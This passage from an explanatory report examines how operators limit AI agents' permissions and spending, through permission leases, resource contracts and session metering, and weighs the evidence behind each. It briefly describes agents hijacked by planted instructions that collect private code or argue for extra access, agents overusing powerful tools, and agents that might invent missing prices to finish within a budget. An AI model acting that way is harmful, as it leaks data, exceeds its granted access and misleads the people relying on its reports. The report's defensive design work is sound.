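The solver typically answers in under a millisecond, and its answer is reliable if the graph is right. Zhang and colleagues trace the errors mainly to the language model that builds the record. In one case, an agent had to format an apology that quoted an offensive remark, and the system treated the quotation as new abuse. Much of the over-blocking comes from their choice to block anything that remained ambiguous. So the formal check helps when someone has already established the facts, but much of the difficulty is in establishing them from ordinary language.

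### Needs that appear during the work

The main objection to choosing permissions in advance is that some needs emerge only during the task. Suppose the analyst opens the customer folder and finds that the prices are in a billing system. A better classifier would not help, because nothing in the task description pointed to that system. Granting access to every system that might matter would restore the broad permissions that per-task permissions are meant to avoid.

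Official guidance now recommends permissions that can change. In May 2026 Singapore convened an international meeting on AI safety, and the recommendations that followed had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They recommend limiting an agent to the minimum permissions that its current task and context require, and adjusting that limit as the task evolves. Wider access should require explicit authorisation, and an agent should not inherit it from permissions assigned at deployment. Developers should tie permissions to the task instead of the agent's lasting identity, and whoever deploys the agent should decide which out-of-scope actions need fresh approval. The recommendations are voluntary, and they don't specify how to find the minimum or what rate of wrongful denials is acceptable.

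One way to follow this advice is to let the agent request more permissions during the task. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a system for coding agents in which the task's contract lists permissions available on demand. An agent changing a timeout setting starts with access to one file and its test. When the change reaches a second file that the contract lists, the system grants access to that file, then revokes it when that part of the work ends. The agent can obtain only listed permissions, so its request to read an unrelated notes file fails. This handles needs that someone foresaw might arise. Access to the analyst's billing system would still require a person, unless the company had listed it.

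People don't review permission requests very reliably. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests were presumably reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that users approve requests indiscriminately, but someone who approves that many may stop reading them. The problem gets worse with several agents. If Noyan's classifier ran separately for the researcher, the analyst and the writer, and independently granted too few permissions on 21% of each agent's tasks, at least one agent would lack a needed permission in about half of all sessions (1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51).

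The request may also be an attack, because an agent that has read a planted instruction can write a convincing reason for opening the billing system. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the prompt to use facts from trusted software, such as the original task and what the session has already accessed, rather than the agent's explanation.

### Showing the agent what a permission costs

Parkinson and colleagues propose another approach, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can take on more, up to a limit that its owner sets. Each extra permission is a lease that ends automatically and uses up part of a slowly refilling budget for every minute the agent holds it. The agent's planner, the model that chooses the next action, receives information beforehand about how much of the budget each option would use, and can return a permission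 early to save budget.

The cost per minute is

s × (sum over extra permissions of power × repetition factor)

In the illustrative settings, power is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The repetition factor starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests. The multiplier s depends on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

s = 1 / (1 − share of the combination already present)

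The standard forbidden combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel to the outside. The value of s is 1.5 when one of these is present and 3 when two are. Trusted software refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the budget.

Suppose a coding agent that has already read public comments must repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1.5 budget units a minute. Reading and writing uses (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, because publishing a change opens a channel to the outside. In a simulated example, an agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then returns both permissions uses 93 units, including a small addition for the second request. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would use 240. In a second simulation, a planted instruction makes an agent collect private code. The rising rate of budget use stops it at eight repositories,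 and the ban on the third part of the combination stops it from publishing the code.

By this standard the market-research session is forbidden because it combines reading web pages, opening customer records and emailing someone outside the company. Dividing the work among three agents doesn't help, because sub-agents share the session's history, and the software keeps a record of what the session has read even after a lease ends. The company would have to approve the email as an exception, or have a trusted process clean the report and hand it to a separate session. This is a significant burden for an ordinary business task, though it requires a person's decision at the riskiest step.

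Whether planners would respond to prices is unknown. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Those agents saw no prices, so showing prices could reduce the overuse, but a model has no natural reason to save its budget, and it might save so eagerly that it fails the task. Parkinson and colleagues propose comparing agents that see no prices, agents told to prefer weaker tools, agents that see prices but have no limit, and agents that have both prices and a limit. Nobody has yet run that comparison, and Parkinson and colleagues chose the settings for the two simulations to make the mechanism visible.

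The limit works even if the planner ignores the prices, as long as every route to a resource passes through the trusted software. Over any period, the agent's extra power multiplied by the time it holds that power cannot exceed the sum of the opening budget, refills and any top-ups the owner approves. With a full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, that is at most 900 units in an hour without top-ups, apart from a small excess while a cancellation takes effect. Charging by the minute suits access that becomes more dangerous the longer an agent holds it. It is less suited to the email, which the writer needs only a few seconds to send. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the owner should either forbid actions nobody can undo or approve each use.

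## Resource contracts that divide a budget before work starts

Before work starts, a resource contract sets how many of the session's 100,000 tokens the analyst may use and what result it must deliver. The analyst's permissions let it open the customer folder but don't limit its token use.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) sets out a formal version. It begins with a case from late 2025 in which two of a system's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Nobody had set a budget or a stopping condition. The case is better treated as an illustration than as typical, because the loss is about 22 times the largest in Khan's catalogue and the paper takes it from a single article on a technology news site.

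A single cap on the whole session would also have stopped that loop. Dividing the budget also keeps one agent from using tokens the others need. If all three sub-agents draw on the same 100,000 tokens, a researcher stuck in a loop can use them all before the writer starts.

An agent that is told its limit in advance can also plan its work. Computer scientists distinguish contract algorithms, which receive their computing budget before they start, from anytime algorithms, which can be interrupted at any moment. Ye and Tan want agents to work like contract algorithms. A research agent that is told it has 45,000 tokens can plan a few searches and save enough tokens to write up its findings. If it isn't told the limit, it may reach it before writing anything down.

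Ye and Tan compared eight popular frameworks for building agents. All eight can limit iterations and running time, and seven fully support token limits, but Ye and Tan found no cost budgets and no rules for dividing a budget among agents. Docker, whose agent software was not in the comparison, documents named budgets that limit cost, tokens and time.

### The seven parts of a contract

Ye and Tan define a contract as

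C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ)

The analyst's contract might look like this:

| Part | What it specifies | The analyst's contract |
|---|---|---|
| I, input | What the agent receives | Two customer files and a question about prices |
| O, output | The format and minimum quality of the result | A table of prices, with a quality score of at least 0.8 |
| S, skills | The tools and abilities it may use | Reading files |
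| R, resources | The most it may consume | 30,000 tokens, 15 model calls and $1.50 |
| T, time | When it starts and how long it has | Ten minutes from activation |
| Φ, success criteria | Weighted conditions for success | The three conditions below |
| Ψ, termination | Events that end the contract regardless of success | A used-up budget, the end of the ten minutes, cancellation or an unrecoverable error |

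The contract lists permissions in S and budgets in R. R can limit several quantities at once, and exhausting any one of them ends the contract. The analyst has to stop after its fifteenth model call, even if it has used only 12,000 tokens.

The agent succeeds if the weights of the conditions it meets add up to at least a threshold θ:

sum of w_i over the conditions met ≥ θ

Suppose the table is scored on whether it covers every customer (weight 0.5), gives a source for every price (0.3) and fits on one page (0.2), and it needs at least 0.8 to pass. A complete, sourced table that runs to two pages scores 0.8 and passes. A complete one-page table without sources scores 0.7 and fails.

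Quality is much harder to check than consumption. Ye and Tan give the example of a code reviewer that must correctly identify 80% of the issues, which someone can verify only by knowing what the issues are. A market report has no answer key, so the company would need a person or another model to score it, and a model's scoring would also consume tokens.

### From draft to final state

A contract starts as a draft. It becomes active if the resources are available, and the software then reserves them and starts monitoring. An active contract ends in exactly one of four states:

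- **Fulfilled:** the agent met the success criteria within its limits.
- **Violated:** it used up one of its resources first.
- **Expired:** it ran out of time.
- **Terminated:** someone cancelled the contract from outside.

The single final state determines when the software releases unused resources and what it records. But the formal conditions leave one common case unclear. Suppose the analyst's last call completes the table but also takes its total over its limit, to 31,000 tokens. Ye and Tan describe a fulfilled contract as one that stayed within its limits, but their formal test for fulfilment checks only the success criteria. A developer has to decide which test to apply first, and whether the orchestrator may use a table that the company has already paid for.

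While the contract is active, the agent can check its utilisation, which is the largest share it has used of any one limit. If the analyst has used 15,000 of its 30,000 tokens (50%) and eight of its ten minutes (80%), its utilisation is 80%. A developer might set a warning at that level.

Ye and Tan use both soft and hard enforcement. Soft enforcement puts the remaining budget in the agent's prompt so that it can economise. Earlier research they cite found that models overshot tight budgets stated this way, so they add hard enforcement, in which software outside the model checks consumption after each action and halts the agent once it reaches a limit. Older research on multi-agent systems relied on penalties for agents that broke their commitments. Penalties mean little to an agent that exists for one task, so Ye and Tan attribute breaches to the orchestrator's allocation, which they record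 for audit.

### Dividing 100,000 tokens

The conservation rule requires that what an agent spends plus what it hands to its sub-agents never exceeds what it was given. Ye and Tan apply it separately to each resource, so spare minutes cannot make up for missing tokens. They suggest holding back a reserve, typically 10% to 15%, for coordination and unexpected costs. There are three ways to divide the rest:

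- **Proportional:** each agent's share depends on an estimate of how complex its part is.
- **Equal:** every agent receives the same amount, which suits tasks whose complexity nobody knows.
- **Negotiated:** agents request amounts and a coordinator decides, with caps because agents may ask for too much.

In the market-research session, the orchestrator holds back 10,000 of its 100,000 tokens and has 90,000 to divide. An equal division gives each sub-agent 30,000. For a proportional division, suppose it gives the researcher, the analyst and the writer weights of 3, 2 and 1:

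researcher: 3/6 × 90,000 = 45,000
analyst: 2/6 × 90,000 = 30,000
writer: 1/6 × 90,000 = 15,000

The researcher finishes first and spends 25,000 tokens. Its unused 20,000 join the reserve in a shared pool, which now holds 30,000. If the analyst uses its full share and the writer needs 22,000, the writer can draw 7,000 from the pool. The session then ends with 23,000 tokens left. Ye and Tan's formula for the pool adds the reserve and the returned tokens but has no term for withdrawals, so the software has to subtract those separately.

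These shares don't divide the work in the same proportions as the tokens. Ye and Tan treat an agent's input as largely fixed by its task, which is reasonable for one call but not for a loop that rereads its context. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the budget counts everything the model reads, 45,000 tokens are enough for six steps, 30,000 for five and 15,000 for three. The researcher gets three times the writer's budget but only twice as many steps. An orchestrator that wants to give the researcher three times as much work needs a larger ratio than 3 to 1. Bai and colleagues found that models underestimate their own consumption, which suggests that the orchestrator won't estimate the best division very reliably.

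Dividing the budget in advance can also stop a session that would have stayed within its total. Suppose the researcher needs 60,000 tokens, the analyst 20,000 and the writer 10,000, or 90,000 in all. The researcher works first and can use only its own 45,000 and the reserve of 10,000, so it stops at 55,000 while tokens the others won't need are still allocated to them. The same limit would stop a researcher in a loop and leave 45,000 tokens for the rest of the work. The division is worthwhile if such loops are common or wasteful enough to justify sometimes stopping sound work.

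Other designs divide the budget less strictly. *Token Budget Contracts for Multi-Agent Large Language Model Orchestration with Confidence-Gated Retrieval* (2026) moves unused tokens to agents whose confidence is too low, giving more to those with higher priority. It reports 40% to 60% lower token use while preserving at least 97% of accuracy, though these are its inventor's own results. In Docker's software, agents that name the same budget share it. Ye's released software, also called *Agent Contracts*, can similarly put a whole team under one budget. Sharing keeps tokens from sitting unused with one agent but gives up the protection that separate contracts provide.

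### A 90% saving with several possible causes

Ye and Tan ran four experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, two small Google models from 2025. The largest used 70 programming problems, 31 easy and 39 of medium difficulty. One agent wrote the code. Another ran it against test cases and either approved it or asked for a revision. The pair attempted each problem twice, once with a contract and once without:

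| | Without a contract | With a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | None | 50,000 |
| Maximum iterations | 6 | 3 |
| Budget information in the prompt | No | Yes, with updates |
| Mean tokens | 34,606 | 3,461 |
| Mean iterations | 3.00 | 1.71 |
| Mean model calls | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Problems solved | 60.0% | 52.9% |

Mean token use fell by 90% (p = 0.0007). But the two arms also differed in their prompts and iteration limits, and the contract limited model calls to six, so the reduction cannot be attributed to the token budget alone.

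The reported variance is too low for the token limit to have stopped any run. With contracts, the variance was 10.1 million, which over 70 runs amounts to a total squared deviation from the mean of about 700 million. A single run of 50,000 tokens would have contributed more than 2 billion. The saving must therefore have come from the other limits and from the agents' prompts, which included the token budget.

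Fewer calls explain only part of the drop in tokens. Mean calls fell by half, while mean tokens divided by mean calls fell from about 3,800 to 770. This ratio probably fell partly because there were no later rounds, in which agents reread longer contexts, and prompts that encouraged brevity may also have lowered it. An experiment that changed one of these factors at a time could separate their effects.

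Without contracts, the standard deviation was about 72,700 tokens, twice the mean, so a few very long runs probably account for much of the gap. Preventing such runs is a good reason to set limits, but contracts may have saved much less than 90% on a typical run.

The pair solved 37 of 70 problems with contracts and 42 without. Ye and Tan report that this difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but a sample this small cannot rule out a real loss of around 15 percentage points. The pair used about 6,500 tokens per solved problem with contracts and about 57,700 without. Contracts are a very good choice if the company can easily retry failures or tolerate them, but less attractive if a person must deal with every failure.

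### Deadlines, quality thresholds and research reports

In another experiment, Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under three kinds of contract, each with its own time limit and amount of reasoning:

| | Urgent | Economical | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended reasoning | None | Low | Medium |
| Time limit | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Mean reasoning tokens | 0 | 718 | 1,519 |
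| Puzzles solved | 70% | 76% | 86% |
| Timed out | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| Solved, among those that finished | 95% | 88% | 96% |

The first five rows are from Ye and Tan, who present the rise from 70% to 86% as a trade-off between quality and resources. The last row follows from their figures if every timeout counts as a failure. Among puzzles finished in time, the success rate was about the same under the urgent and balanced contracts. The success and timeout rates both differ by 16 percentage points between the two contracts, so the shorter deadline could account for the whole difference in success. This is evidence that a time limit affects results, but not that more reasoning improved the answers.

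In a test of 24 crisis-communication tasks, a single agent whose contract set a quality threshold of 0.80 and a limit on iterations used 23% fewer tokens than an agent without a contract (p = 0.005). The difference in quality was not significant (p = 0.32), but the test was too small to show that quality was equal. On one task, the agent without a contract kept evaluating its own draft and never submitted it, while the agent with a contract finished.

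The remaining experiment closely resembles the market-research session. A researcher, an analyser and a reporter produced reports on 50 topics, with and without contracts. The contracts divided at most 100,000 tokens among the agents and limited the researcher to six web searches. Several language models judged the reports. The variance in quality was 26.7 times lower with contracts, but one disastrous report produced without a contract caused most of that difference. Excluding that report, the variance was 1.4 times lower, and Ye and Tan put the probability that contracts reduced the variance at 88.5%. The result is suggestive, but it depends on how often such disasters happen, and one case in 50 is too few to establish that.

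### Zero violations and a 16,000-token overrun

Ye and Tan report no violations of the conservation rule in the 50 contracted research runs. They also report that in one of those runs an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. Both statements can be true because the conservation rule has two versions:

allocation: sum of the agents' budgets ≤ session budget
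consumption: sum of the agents' spending ≤ session budget

The experiment checked the first version. The software compares the allocations with the total before it issues them, so finding zero violations mainly shows that this comparison works. An agent that later overspends doesn't change what the orchestrator allocated. The run with the overrun satisfied the second version only if the other two agents used no more than 44,000 tokens combined.

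Hard enforcement didn't prevent the overrun because the software gets a call's token count only when the call ends. Suppose the analyst has used 28,000 of its 30,000 tokens. Because the analyst is still below its limit, the software allows another call, which reads 12,000 tokens and writes 3,000, bringing the total to 43,000. The software can refuse the next call, but the provider will still charge for this one. Ye and Tan acknowledge this limitation and say that the main value of contracts is protection over many calls.

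A stricter check could refuse any call whose worst case exceeds the remaining budget. The software can calculate that worst case by estimating the input from the text it is about to send and setting a maximum length for the output. With this check, the analyst could not make the 15,000-token call with 2,000 tokens left. However, the check would also refuse calls that might have turned out short enough. Keeping the worst cases up to date also gets harder when several agents share one budget at the same time.

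Ye and Tan would like providers to let software cancel a response midway and keep the partial text, or reserve tokens with a guaranteed limit. Until providers do, the budget's reserve has to absorb overruns, and the usual 10% to 15% may be too small. On a budget of 100,000 tokens, that is 10,000 to 15,000 tokens, less than the 16,000 by which that one agent overspent.

### Checking the whole plan before the first call

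In May 2026, Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, proposed checking the entire division before any model runs. Their system, Code-Agent, first chooses a team of agents for a programming task. It then examines the delegation graph, a diagram of which agent hands work to which. Each agent's budget has six parts: iterations, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. For every agent A and each of the six quantities, the plan must satisfy

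A's own spending + sum of its sub-agents' budgets ≤ A's budget

The orchestrator in the market-research session passes this test for tokens, since 10,000 + 45,000 + 30,000 + 15,000 = 100,000. If it gave each sub-agent the full 100,000, the sum would be 310,000 and the software would reject the plan before any agent used a token. The check takes little compute because it visits each agent and each link once. Ye and Tan's software also compares budgets when an orchestrator issues contracts, but Talluri and colleagues' check covers every level of delegation before the first call.

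Their theorem states that if every agent meets the condition, the whole session stays within the orchestrator's budget, however often agents retry. The proof starts with agents that have no sub-agents, each of which stays within its own budget. It then moves up one level. A parent's spending and its sub-agents' budgets fit within the parent's budget, so everything below the parent fits too. Repeating the step eventually reaches the orchestrator. The theorem assumes that:

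- every tool call has a fixed cost in each of the six quantities
- every search of the code index ends within a fixed depth, so that each agent's run is finite
- an agent chooses from a finite number of actions at each step.

The parent's own spending is easy to overlook. Talluri and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an orchestrator that has 30 iterations and 100 tool calls and gives all of them to its three sub-agents. The sub-agents' budgets fit, but a single iteration by the orchestrator would exceed the limit. The full proof includes the parent's spending. Nobody knows that amount before the session, so a developer has to set aside a maximum for it, as the reserve of 10,000 tokens does.

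The proof also holds only if each agent stays within its own budget, and Talluri and colleagues rely on their software to ensure this. But before each call, the published procedure checks only whether the running total has reached the limit, so an agent that has used 99,000 of its 100,000 tokens can still make a call that uses 6,000. Checking the plan in advance catches faulty divisions of the budget, but it doesn't prevent a single large call from exceeding an agent's share.

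Model calls don't have fixed costs either. For variable costs, Talluri and colleagues offer a guarantee about average spending, which is compatible with many individual sessions going over. They add a bound on the probability of exceeding the budget by t tokens:

probability ≤ exp(−2t² / (n × M²))

Here n is the maximum number of steps and M is the most tokens one step can use. With their figures of 50 steps and 6,000 tokens, the chance of using twice a 100,000-token budget is at most about 0.0015%. The chance of exceeding the budget by 10% is at most 89%, a bound too loose to be of much use to the company. Limiting both the number and the size of calls gives a firmer guarantee, because 16 calls of at most 6,000 tokens can never use more than 96,000.

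There is little empirical evidence for the budget check. Talluri and colleagues used a simulated test environment and postponed the standard coding benchmarks. Code-Agent completed all five of its test workflows, but each used only about 6,000 tokens of its standard single-agent budget of 100,000, so the tests didn't strain the limits. The check also requires the agents to be known in advance, whereas an orchestrator like the one in Anthropic's research system may start another sub-agent when it finds a gap. The software would then have to check the new contract against what remains of the budget.

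### Three earlier designs

*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network in which one computer announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcer awards a contract to the most suitable bidder. The winner can divide its task and subcontract the parts. An announcement describes the task, who may bid, what a bid must contain and when bidding closes, but it doesn't include a budget for the work. Ye and Tan keep subcontracting and add limits on what each contractor may consume.

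Telescript, a 1990s system for programs that travel between computers, limited what those programs could consume. Each travelling agent had a permit that it could read but not extend, according to *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996). It could give agents it created only capabilities it had itself, and it had to share its allowance with them. A mailing-list message, *More crypto in real life* (1994), explains that the permit limited an agent's lifetime, size and total spending, partly so that users wouldn't have to pay for a runaway agent. Telescript thus combined attenuation with a shared budget decades before language-model agents. Unlike Ye and Tan's contract, the permit didn't specify the result an agent had to deliver.

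Ethereum, a blockchain that runs small programs, measures their work in units called gas. The person who starts a program sets a maximum, and the network deducts gas for each instruction as the program runs. If the gas runs out, the network undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee. A program that calls another can pass on at most 63/64 of its remaining gas, so it keeps a little to finish its own work, and any gas the called program doesn't use is returned. This resembles a budget that holds back a reserve and returns unused amounts to a pool, but Ethereum can enforce its limit much more strictly because it calculates the gas for each instruction before executing it and can stop a program partway through. An orchestrator can measure exactly how much of the budget a model call used only after the call finishes.

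## Metering the whole session while it runs

Metering relies on a running total of the tokens used in a session. Software can add each finished model call's tokens to this total before it allows the next call. The company sets one limit for the session, which all the agents share, and software outside the model intervenes when the usage looks wrong. This would let the researcher finish when it needs 60,000 tokens and the other agents need few, whereas dividing the budget in advance stopped it at 55,000.

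Advocates of metering argue that forecasts of a session's cost are unreliable. Bai and colleagues found that attempts by one model at one problem could differ 30-fold in cost. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, say that setting an accurate token budget for a multi-step task in advance is often impractical. Advocates would rather measure actual spending, redirect a session that is going wrong, and stop it only as a last resort, because stopping a sound session wastes the money already spent on it.

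### Limits that miss a runaway session

A limit on each request is too narrow to catch a loop. In the 50-step loop whose input costs $5.61 without caching, the input to the largest call costs 22 cents, so a limit of 25 cents per call would probably allow every step, and the session would exceed its $5 budget. Limiting the number of steps is better but controls spending imprecisely, because the last step reads 50 times as much as the first.

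A monthly limit is too broad because one runaway session could use up the money for all the others, even if the limit is enforced in real time. Cloudflare (2026) offers a gateway, a service that passes requests on to model providers, which adds up spending as it happens and can block the next request or send it to a cheaper model. But its limits cover a day, a week or a month, not a single session. Microsoft, which published a metering system called TokenOps in August 2026, argues that a monthly cap takes effect only after the overspending has finished, though this isn't true of real-time caps like Cloudflare's.

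Limits on an API key, the credential that software uses to identify itself to a provider, have a similar problem. If several sessions share a key, nobody can tell which one spent the money. Cloudflare describes companies that give every engineer the same key and cannot explain their monthly bill. If the researcher, the analyst and the writer each have their own key, each key's limit covers only one of the session's three agents.

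TokenOps gives each session an identifier and attaches it to every call, even when the agents use different keys, providers or machines. The software can then charge all the calls to the same $5 budget and show how much each agent and each call spent. The agents also need a shared count of spending. In an early version, each process kept its own count, so two agents could each spend the full budget.

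Trusted software has to assign the identifier, because an agent that could choose its own could get a fresh budget by choosing a new one. Cloudflare acknowledges a similar weakness in its ordinary limits, where the gateway accepts whatever labels the application attaches to a request.

### Steering before halting

Microsoft derives its policies from the parts of a session's cost: the tokens in each call, the number of steps each agent takes and the number of agents working in parallel. One policy limits the total and nine others each watch one of these parts:

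| What goes wrong | What TokenOps does |
|---|---|
| Spending reaches the cap | Halts the session |
| The next call could cost more than what remains | Shortens its output or halts the session |
| Spending passes about 80% of the cap | Switches to a cheaper model and trims the prompt, once per session |
| The session makes too many calls | Halts the session |
| The same action keeps producing the same result | Inserts a correction, then halts |
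| An agent calls a tool incorrectly or names one that doesn't exist | Returns an error message, and halts if it happens again |
| A response degenerates into repetition | Cancels it and retries a limited number of times |
| The prompt nears the model's maximum length | Removes duplicated text |
| A tool returns too much text | Stores the text and passes on a reference to it |
| Too many calls run at once | Queues or rejects some of them |

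A policy can act before a call, after it, or on a timer between calls. Each policy is ordinary code that checks a condition and triggers a response. Microsoft keeps language models out of these decisions so that the system under control doesn't decide whether to stop itself.

The possible responses are steering, which changes the next call and lets the session continue, and halting, which refuses every later call until an operator resumes the session. Steering comes first because halting a legitimate session causes the kind of outage the controls are supposed to prevent.

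Suppose the market-research session has spent $4 of its $5. TokenOps switches the agents to a cheaper model, say Claude Sonnet 5.5, and adds an instruction to answer from what they already have. At $4.90, an agent prepares a call that would read 20,000 fresh tokens for about 4 cents and write up to 8,000 tokens for about 9 cents more. Only 10 cents remain, so TokenOps lowers the maximum output to about 5,000 tokens. If spending still reaches $5, the session halts. The lower limit keeps the call within the budget, but a report that needs 7,000 tokens will break off partway.

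Microsoft demonstrated this order with a research agent whose search results had missing text and masked prices. The agent couldn't complete its task, so it kept searching. As spending rose, the software switched models and told the agent to use the results it had, then limited the length of the next response, then halted the session. The log recorded which policy ended the session and at which step.

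### Twenty-seven trials

Microsoft reports 27 scored trials, using scenarios from browser-use and MetaGPT, two frameworks for building agents. It compared TokenOps with no controls at all:

| | No controls | TokenOps |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1.839 | $0.388 |
| Mean cost per session | $0.068 | $0.014 |
| Sessions finished within the cap | 18 of 27 (67%) | 26 of 27 (96%) |

Mean cost fell by 79%. Microsoft labels the means as cost per completed session, but they equal the totals divided by 27, so they appear to include sessions that didn't finish within the cap. A halted session would then be counted as a low-cost session.

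The test doesn't include a plain cap, which would also have saved money. The completion figures are better evidence for steering, because a plain cap would have halted sessions that went over the limit, whereas with TokenOps eight more sessions finished within it. If the trials were independent, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference (p ≈ 0.01, Fisher exact test). But 27 small trials from two frameworks, run by the system's own developer, are weak evidence of how TokenOps would perform in a session with a $5 budget and three agents.

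A session can also finish within the cap and produce an incorrect result. If an agent can't find a competitor's prices and is told to answer from what it has, it can leave the prices out or invent them, and either report would finish within the cap. Microsoft acknowledges this limitation and cites research in which more than half of multi-agent failures came from how people specified the task or how the agents verified their work. A cost policy cannot detect those failures. Microsoft would like future budgets to depend on the value of the result, with more money for sessions likely to pass a test or resolve a customer's problem, but it has not built this.

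It also hasn't yet measured how often the policies halt the wrong session. The rule against repetition could easily cause such mistakes, because an agent that checks every minute whether a colleague has uploaded a file repeats an action with the same result, just as an agent stuck in a loop does.

### Session limits in current products

Other companies' products also document control of a whole session, though Microsoft presents it as the missing layer. Microsoft's comparison lists the budgets in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, as applying to projects and users. LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes limits on both the number of model calls and the dollars spent in each session, such as 25 calls and $5. Every call carries a session identifier, and the gateway can reject calls that lack one. The counters expire after an hour by default, so a company with longer sessions would need to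 change that setting.

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a dollar limit shared by all the agents in a session on Anthropic's hosted agent service. The total includes model tokens, web searches at one cent each and running time at 8 cents an hour. It uses public list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the limit before its actual bill does. The time limit in Docker's *Budget* counts only the time agents spend working, not time spent waiting for the user.

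OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains how a user can give Codex, the company's coding agent, a lasting objective with a budget. When the budget runs out, Codex should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any obstacles, and identify the next useful step. OpenAI's sample configuration file for Codex, *示例配置*, also lists a token budget with regular reminders, but marks it as under development and off by default. Vaughan's independent account of this feature, *Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation*, reports that all the agents in a session draw on the token budget and that, when it runs out, each one stops at the next point where the software records its usage.

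The sources disagree about the default token weights for this budget. OpenAI's configuration file gives tokens the model reads and tokens it writes the same default weight of 1.0, while Vaughan reports a default of 0.1 for tokens it reads. A call that reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 would use 21,000 tokens of the budget with OpenAI's weights and 3,000 with Vaughan's, so a budget of 100,000 would cover either four such calls or 33. A company that uses the feature should set the weights itself.

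AWS's *Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* gives design advice that a company has to implement through its own policies. Besides automatic cutoffs, it recommends gradual throttling when the whole system approaches its daily budget. It also recommends a separate limit on tool calls, since the company pays for both the tool and the tokens needed to read its output.

| | What the session limit covers | What happens at the limit |
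|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Model calls and dollars | The gateway refuses further calls |
| Anthropic | Dollars at list price | The session pauses |
| Docker | Dollars, tokens and working time | The session stops, with no offer to continue |
| OpenAI, Codex Goals | The objective's budget | Codex stops substantive work and summarises |
| AWS | Iterations, tool calls and cost | The company's own controls cut the session off |

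None of these limits is exact. Anthropic and Docker check the total between calls or turns, so work already in progress continues. On Anthropic's service, the excess can reach one request per agent. If three agents each start a 22-cent call just before the session reaches $5, the total could end at almost $5.66. TokenOps prevents much of this excess by checking the worst case before each call.

A dollar limit also requires a price for every model. Docker leaves unpriced models out of the total and displays a warning, while Anthropic refuses to start a session with a dollar limit if one of its agents uses an unpriced model. Refusing is safer, because a company that misses Docker's warning may not realize that part of the session has no spending limit. Docker also keeps its counters in memory, so a restart resets the session's budget even if the conversation continues.

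### When a session stops before it has written anything

*Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), a tutorial for Anthropic's service, tests a limit on a task very similar to the market-research session. One agent had to research software vendors and write a brief about the market. Avilla set the limit at 10 cents to force an early stop. The session paused at 12 cents, after 14 seconds of activity and 11 tool calls, ten of them web searches. The agent hadn't yet written any of the brief. At the documented price of one cent each, the searches alone would have used up the limit.

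Avilla then raised the limit to $5. The agent continued where it had stopped and completed the brief for a total of $1.83, about 18 times the original limit. This demonstration covers one session, and nobody scored the brief, but it shows why pausing a session is better than ending it. Had the session ended at 12 cents, the company would have paid for ten searches and received no brief.

Someone still has to decide what happens after a pause, so a session that pauses at midnight may wait until morning. Anthropic can notify another program, which could raise the limit automatically, but a program that always does so removes the limit in practice. The decision is also hard to make well when an agent has only gathered sources, because it has produced little that a manager could assess.

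### Telling the agent what remains

A softer approach, which Ye and Tan's contracts also use, is to tell the agent how much of its budget is left. In *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), Han and colleagues put a token budget into prompts for reasoning problems. A reasonable budget shortened the model's reasoning, but with a very small one the model overshot, sometimes using more tokens than it did under a larger budget. They called this effect token elasticity.

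Liu and colleagues applied the idea to agents that search the web. Their Budget Tracker first gives the agent advice on how to behave at different budget levels, then gives it the number of calls used and remaining for each tool after every tool call. They tested three 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on three sets of difficult search questions. Each agent could make at most 100 searches and open at most 100 pages per question. Averaged over three runs, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points. Some of these gains are within the variation between runs, but accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and question set.

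The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions, show what the tracker changed:

| | Limit per tool | Accuracy | Mean searches | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracker | 10 | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2 cents |
| Without tracker | 30 | 10.5% | 13.8 | 8.0 cents |
| Without tracker | 100 | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9 cents |
| With tracker | 10 | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 matched the accuracy of the ordinary agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. But when both agents had a limit of 10, the one with the tracker cost 31% more. Its instructions were to make the best use of the available resources, and it used more of them. A company that shows its agents a budget in order to save money may therefore spend more, at least while the limit stays the same.

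The table also shows that a higher limit does little for an agent that doesn't know about it. Raising the limit from 30 to 100 added fewer than one search per question on average, because the ordinary agent usually stopped when it thought it had an answer or was stuck.

Liu and colleagues also built a fuller system, BATS, which plans its searches around the remaining budget and checks each proposed answer before deciding whether to continue, change direction or stop. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it raised accuracy on BrowseComp from 12.6% to 24.6% without further training. Part of that gain came from starting new attempts until the budget ran out, since accuracy was 18.7% when BATS stopped at its first verified answer.

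These experiments show that budget information helps an agent plan. They don't test whether an agent would obey a budget, because the software ended each attempt when any tool's allowance ran out, before the agent could exceed it.

### A countdown and a hard stop

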